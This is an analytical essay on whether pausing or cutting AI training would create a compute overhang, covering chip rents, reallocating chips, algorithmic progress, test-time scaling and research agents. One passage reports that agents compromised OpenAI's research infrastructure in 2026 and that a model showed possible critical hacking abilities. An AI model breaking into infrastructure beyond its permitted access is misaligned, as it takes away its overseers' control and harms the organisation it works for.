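A developer who pays 14 percent less gets about 16 percent more compute for the same money (1 / 0.86). If chips provide 30 percent more compute for the same money each year, that gain would normally take about seven months (ln 1.16 / ln 1.30 = 0.57 years).

A newer estimate makes the discount look smaller. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, and found that performance per dollar had grown about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a range of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, the 14 percent discount is worth four and a half months of progress. The measure tracks what buyers bought, so it rises when they move to a better generation of chips. It grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. The discount would have been worth about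 two and a half years of progress in the slow period and less than three months in the fast one.

The growth of the largest training runs matters more to a leading lab. They grow four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate 16 percent more compute equals about five weeks of growth. The discount may also shrink to 5 percent within a year, as it does in the earlier model, so a developer who takes several months to prepare a large run would miss much of it.

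### Taking chips back from customers

AI Impacts defines an overhang to include any chips that people could divert, so chips that serve users are still part of it. A lab that halves its research compute and uses the freed chips to serve customers can later double its research compute by moving those chips back, without renting more.

A lab can move chips back to research at a much lower cost if it filled them by cutting prices than if it filled them from a queue of waiting customers. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's accounts, the company doubles its serving by cutting prices. At an elasticity of 1.11, its revenue over six months rises only from $16.3 billion to $17.4 billion. If it raised the price again, it would lose the extra customers and $1.1 billion of revenue, but recover about $2.7 billion of research compute. If waiting customers had instead taken all the chips at the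 old price, the same reversal would cost it $16.3 billion in revenue.

A lab can move chips between uses quickly, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes what happened after agents compromised the company's research infrastructure. On July 20 OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with more restrictions, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On August 7 it restricted its Astra model further because of signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

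These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the GPUs in these workloads before the August restriction, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI concludes that "compute remains valuable and flexible" when a company adds new controls.

The evidence covers one week of reinforcement learning at one lab, and the chips moved from one kind of research to another without being taken from customers. But it also gives reason to doubt the first step of the overhang argument. A restriction on one class of models may free hardly any compute for inference, because researchers find other uses for it.

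Chips take longer to return to training under other arrangements. After the first few months of its original lease to Anthropic, SpaceX could have reclaimed its training chips on 90 days' notice. A take-or-pay contract for several years would delay their return much longer, and chips that can only run inference cannot be used for training at all.

### A stock that grows on flat spending

Epoch AI notes that the stock of compute can keep growing for years even if chip spending does not rise. The example here again starts from a capacity of 1, with 0.6 delivered in the year before the cut. If buyers keep spending the same amount and chips improve by 30 percent a year, deliveries add 0.78 in the first year, 1.01 in the second and 1.32 in the third. Capacity reaches 1.8, then 2.8, then 4.1, if nobody retires old chips. Even if spending halves, capacity is about 2.6 after three years.

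Now suppose labs hold their research compute at half its old level for those three years, using 0.125 of the original capacity, and then go back to using a quarter of all compute. With flat spending, a quarter of the stock would by then be slightly larger than the whole stock at the time of the cut, so their research compute would rise about eightfold.

Whether this counts as an overhang depends on what it is compared with. The labs would be no further ahead than if they had kept using a quarter of the same growing stock all along, and they would have missed three years of experiments. They also would not have paid less per chip than anyone else. But a rise that would have taken three years would happen at once, the kind of jump that worries people who oppose a pause.

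The labs could not make the whole jump without taking chips from users, who would by then rely on them. A government or a board might find that harder to accept than letting labs use idle chips, but it would not make the move technically difficult.

### Saving up for a later run

A lab that serves more customers during a cut also earns money it can spend on training later. Epoch AI makes the general point that fast revenue growth allows Anthropic and OpenAI to secure a larger share of the world's compute.

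The amount a lab could save depends heavily on how easily it can sell the freed compute. Six months of Anthropic's research compute cost about $5.4 billion if research took 60 percent of its compute bill. In the extreme case where waiting customers bought all the freed compute at the old price, the extra $16.3 billion of revenue would pay for about 18 months of research at the old rate. At a demand elasticity of 1.11, the extra $1.1 billion would pay for five weeks. If every lab cut its prices together and the elasticity was 0.55, revenue would fall, leaving no extra money to save.

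The more of the freed chips inference absorbs, the more money labs have to return to training later. This weakens the usual reply to the overhang argument, because the strong demand that keeps chips expensive also makes labs richer. But labs might repay lenders or spend the money on products and staff instead of saving it. If several labs returned to training at the same time, they would also bid against each other for the same chips.

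### Better methods on the same chips

Researchers can keep improving training methods while large training runs are on hold. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. The record in March 2026 was under 86 seconds. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, reports that by some measures efficiency on this task has improved 700-fold since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. That is roughly 2.5-fold a year.

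Contestants need few chips to test an idea, and some of the ideas prove useful outside the contest. Muon, an optimizer (the rule for adjusting a model's parameters), came from the speedrun and is now widely used. A cut that stopped all large runs would not affect this kind of work.

If methods for large models also improved 2.5-fold a year, and a cut slowed them to half that pace on a logarithmic scale, then after one year the same chips would do the work of about 1.6 times as many, much more than the 1.16 times from the discount. The lab would still be behind where it would have been without the cut, but its next model would be a bigger step up from the last one.

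Small experiments have limits. METR notes that a lab may not learn how a new pre-training method performs on a frontier model until it has spent millions of dollars on compute. A lab coming back from a long pause would have many promising methods that nobody had tried at scale, and would need time to find out which worked.

Falling prices are further evidence of this. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about 5- to 10-fold a year. But this figure includes the effect of cheaper hardware, and much of the gain comes from newly trained small models, so a deep cut in training would slow the decline.

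### More compute per question

Even a lab that trains nothing new can get better answers by using more compute on each question. The simplest way is to let the model try several times. If it has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of being correct, at least one of ten will be correct 89 percent of the time. The lab then needs a way to tell which answer is right, such as running the code or checking a proof. Without one, extra attempts are much less useful.

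In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) worked out how a developer should train a model that will make many attempts at each problem. A training run takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Writing one token takes about 2*N* operations, so *k* attempts take about 2*Nk* operations per token. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore make ten attempts with the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one.

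One study fitted formulas to 106 models and found that, for a fixed training budget, the developer should train a much smaller model on much more text than the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter suggests. Models trained this way in the study did better than those that followed the usual rule. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so it is unclear how far the result extends to frontier models. If it does, chips with little memory become more useful, since they have trouble with large models.

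However, training and inference are only partly substitutes. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) models a system that draws several answers and picks the one a scoring model rates highest. In this simplified model, extra inference beats extra training when the scoring model is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), which also uses a simplified model, finds that additional training can raise the return on additional attempts, so the best plan puts more of the budget into training until that effect levels off.

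Suppose a model cannot solve half the problems, so *p* is zero for them, and *p* is 20 percent for the rest. By the formula, ten attempts would solve 45 percent of all problems, and a thousand would solve only 50 percent. More training can bring some of the unsolved half within reach. A lab that moved all its chips to inference would therefore see an improvement at first and then diminishing returns.

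### Answers that become training data

A lab that paused training could use its spare chips to generate data for later training, and that work would count as inference at the time.

Customers can do the same. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on, a practice known as distillation. If each answer had 800 tokens, the average on OpenRouter, that would be about 10 billion output tokens. At $25 per million, Anthropic's price for Opus 5, they would cost about $260,000, not counting input. A leading lab that sells more inference may therefore also be selling its followers some of its research results, for a small fraction of what the research cost.

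### Inference that does research

Agents now do much of the work of building AI models, so some of the compute that counts as inference goes directly into research. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which reported in September that the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of agent output a day by mid-August, at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Together, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour. Before June, they had worked less than the humans did.

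A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median for October at $2,400 a day. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives more of its results:

| Measure | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 human hours that agents finished unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Agent workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |

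The success rates are estimates, and researchers changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better delegation may explain part of the rise. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgment, yet in a survey of 101 people the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

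These agents don't yet use many chips. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers (an invented number) who each used $2,400 a day for 250 working days, they would use $600 million a year, about 1 percent of the $50 billion the company planned to spend on compute in 2026. This estimate is too low if a few people use far more than the median. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day for the top users.

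But the total was growing very fast. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the trend up to the autumn, and the rise from $600 to $2,400 in about two months fits it. Six more doublings would take the $600 million to $38 billion. No company would let that happen without a very large return, and list prices are well above what the compute costs. Still, a lab's own agents could take up a lot of freed compute. This would look like absorption in the rental market, but the lab would be using the chips to get to its next model sooner.

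How much sooner is hard to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up.

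Compute for experiments could become a bottleneck if labs cut it. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as agents remove other obstacles. In METR's July test of agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments made up about 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup wasted some of this, because the agents had four H100 servers available the whole time. If experiments are 80 percent of the cost, each dollar spent on the agents requires four dollars of experiments.

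In the same test, agents beat people only on small budgets. METR estimated that human experts needed about $2,500 of labor to make the training run 1 percent faster. The best agents achieved more per dollar, but only up to a total of at most $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did. Agents have improved since July, but the test suggests that a lab couldn't turn a large block of spare chips into research progress simply by running more agents.

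This matters for proposals, such as the one from the AI Futures Project, for a pause in which companies use all their compute for inference. If the rule let a lab's own agents run experiments, research would continue but be counted as inference. If it banned the experiments but allowed the agents, the agents could still write code, analyse old results and prepare data, but progress would slow much more.

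### Who would gain from cheaper chips?

A modest fall in rents would help the leading labs only a little. They rent much of their compute under long contracts at agreed prices, so a lower market price reduces only what they pay for new capacity. Google and Meta own most of their chips, and would give up less income by using them for research instead of renting them out or serving customers. For all of these companies, being able to take chips back from users is worth more than the discount.

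Second-tier developers would gain more. Denain and Wu report that Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to mid-2025. A 14 percent saving would have been $30 million, slightly more than the roughly $27 million its final training runs cost. That is a substantial gain for a company that copies methods already known to work. But not all of these companies could benefit. The American rule that ended Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in Southeast Asia would also keep them from renting much of the compute that American labs gave up.

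Companies that release open-weight models are mostly in the same position, and some are the same companies. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in hacking ability. If the leading labs stopped improving their models, followers could close a gap of that size fairly soon even if rents didn't fall.

A 14 percent discount would matter least to universities. At $2.74 an hour per H100, a university with $1 million can rent about 42 of them for a year, and the discount would raise that to 48. Either number is enough to compete in the NanoGPT speedrun but too few to train a frontier model.

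### Three outcomes

The table compares three outcomes of a cut. The middle row uses the price fall from the case in which research takes half of all compute. The 80 percent in the last row is an assumption, chosen to keep rents well above the cost of power. The fourth column shows how long ordinary chip improvements would take to match the saving, at 49 and at 30 percent a year. The fifth shows the equivalent growth in the largest training runs, at 4.5-fold a year. The last shows the cost of a run of 10^25 operations on H100s at a quarter of their peak speed. At the October rent, that run would cost $31 million.

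| Outcome | Fall in rents | Compute for the same money | Ordinary chip progress | Growth of the largest runs | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full absorption | 14% | 1.16 times | 4½ to 7 months | 5 weeks | $26 million |
| Partial absorption | 33% | 1.5 times | 12 to 18 months | 3 months | $21 million |
| True glut | 80% | 5 times | 4 to 6 years | 13 months | $6 million |

If inference absorbs all the freed compute, the best models improve more slowly during the cut. Followers catch up mainly because the leaders have slowed, and the discount contributes little. How fast capabilities rise afterwards depends on the leaders' reserve of serving chips, the money they have earned, and what researchers and agents have learned during the cut. The rise could be large and would come from the companies that already lead.

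If inference absorbs only part of the freed compute, the companies just behind the leaders benefit. A second-tier developer that kept its budget could train with 50% more compute, equal to three months of growth. If compute were all that separated it from the leaders, that would close about half of a six-month gap. The developer would have to act while compute prices were low, a period that lasts at least a year in the model when research takes half of all compute.

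A true glut brings the overhang the original argument describes, but it also tends to come with a crash, and developers lose funding. If a startup's budget and chip rents both fall by 80 percent, it can rent only as many chips as before. The gains go to organisations whose money comes from outside the AI industry. The university with $1 million could now rent about 210 H100s for the year, while OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A government, or a company like Google or Meta with a large income from advertising, could rent or buy hundreds of thousands of chips and train far more for its money than anyone could before the crash.
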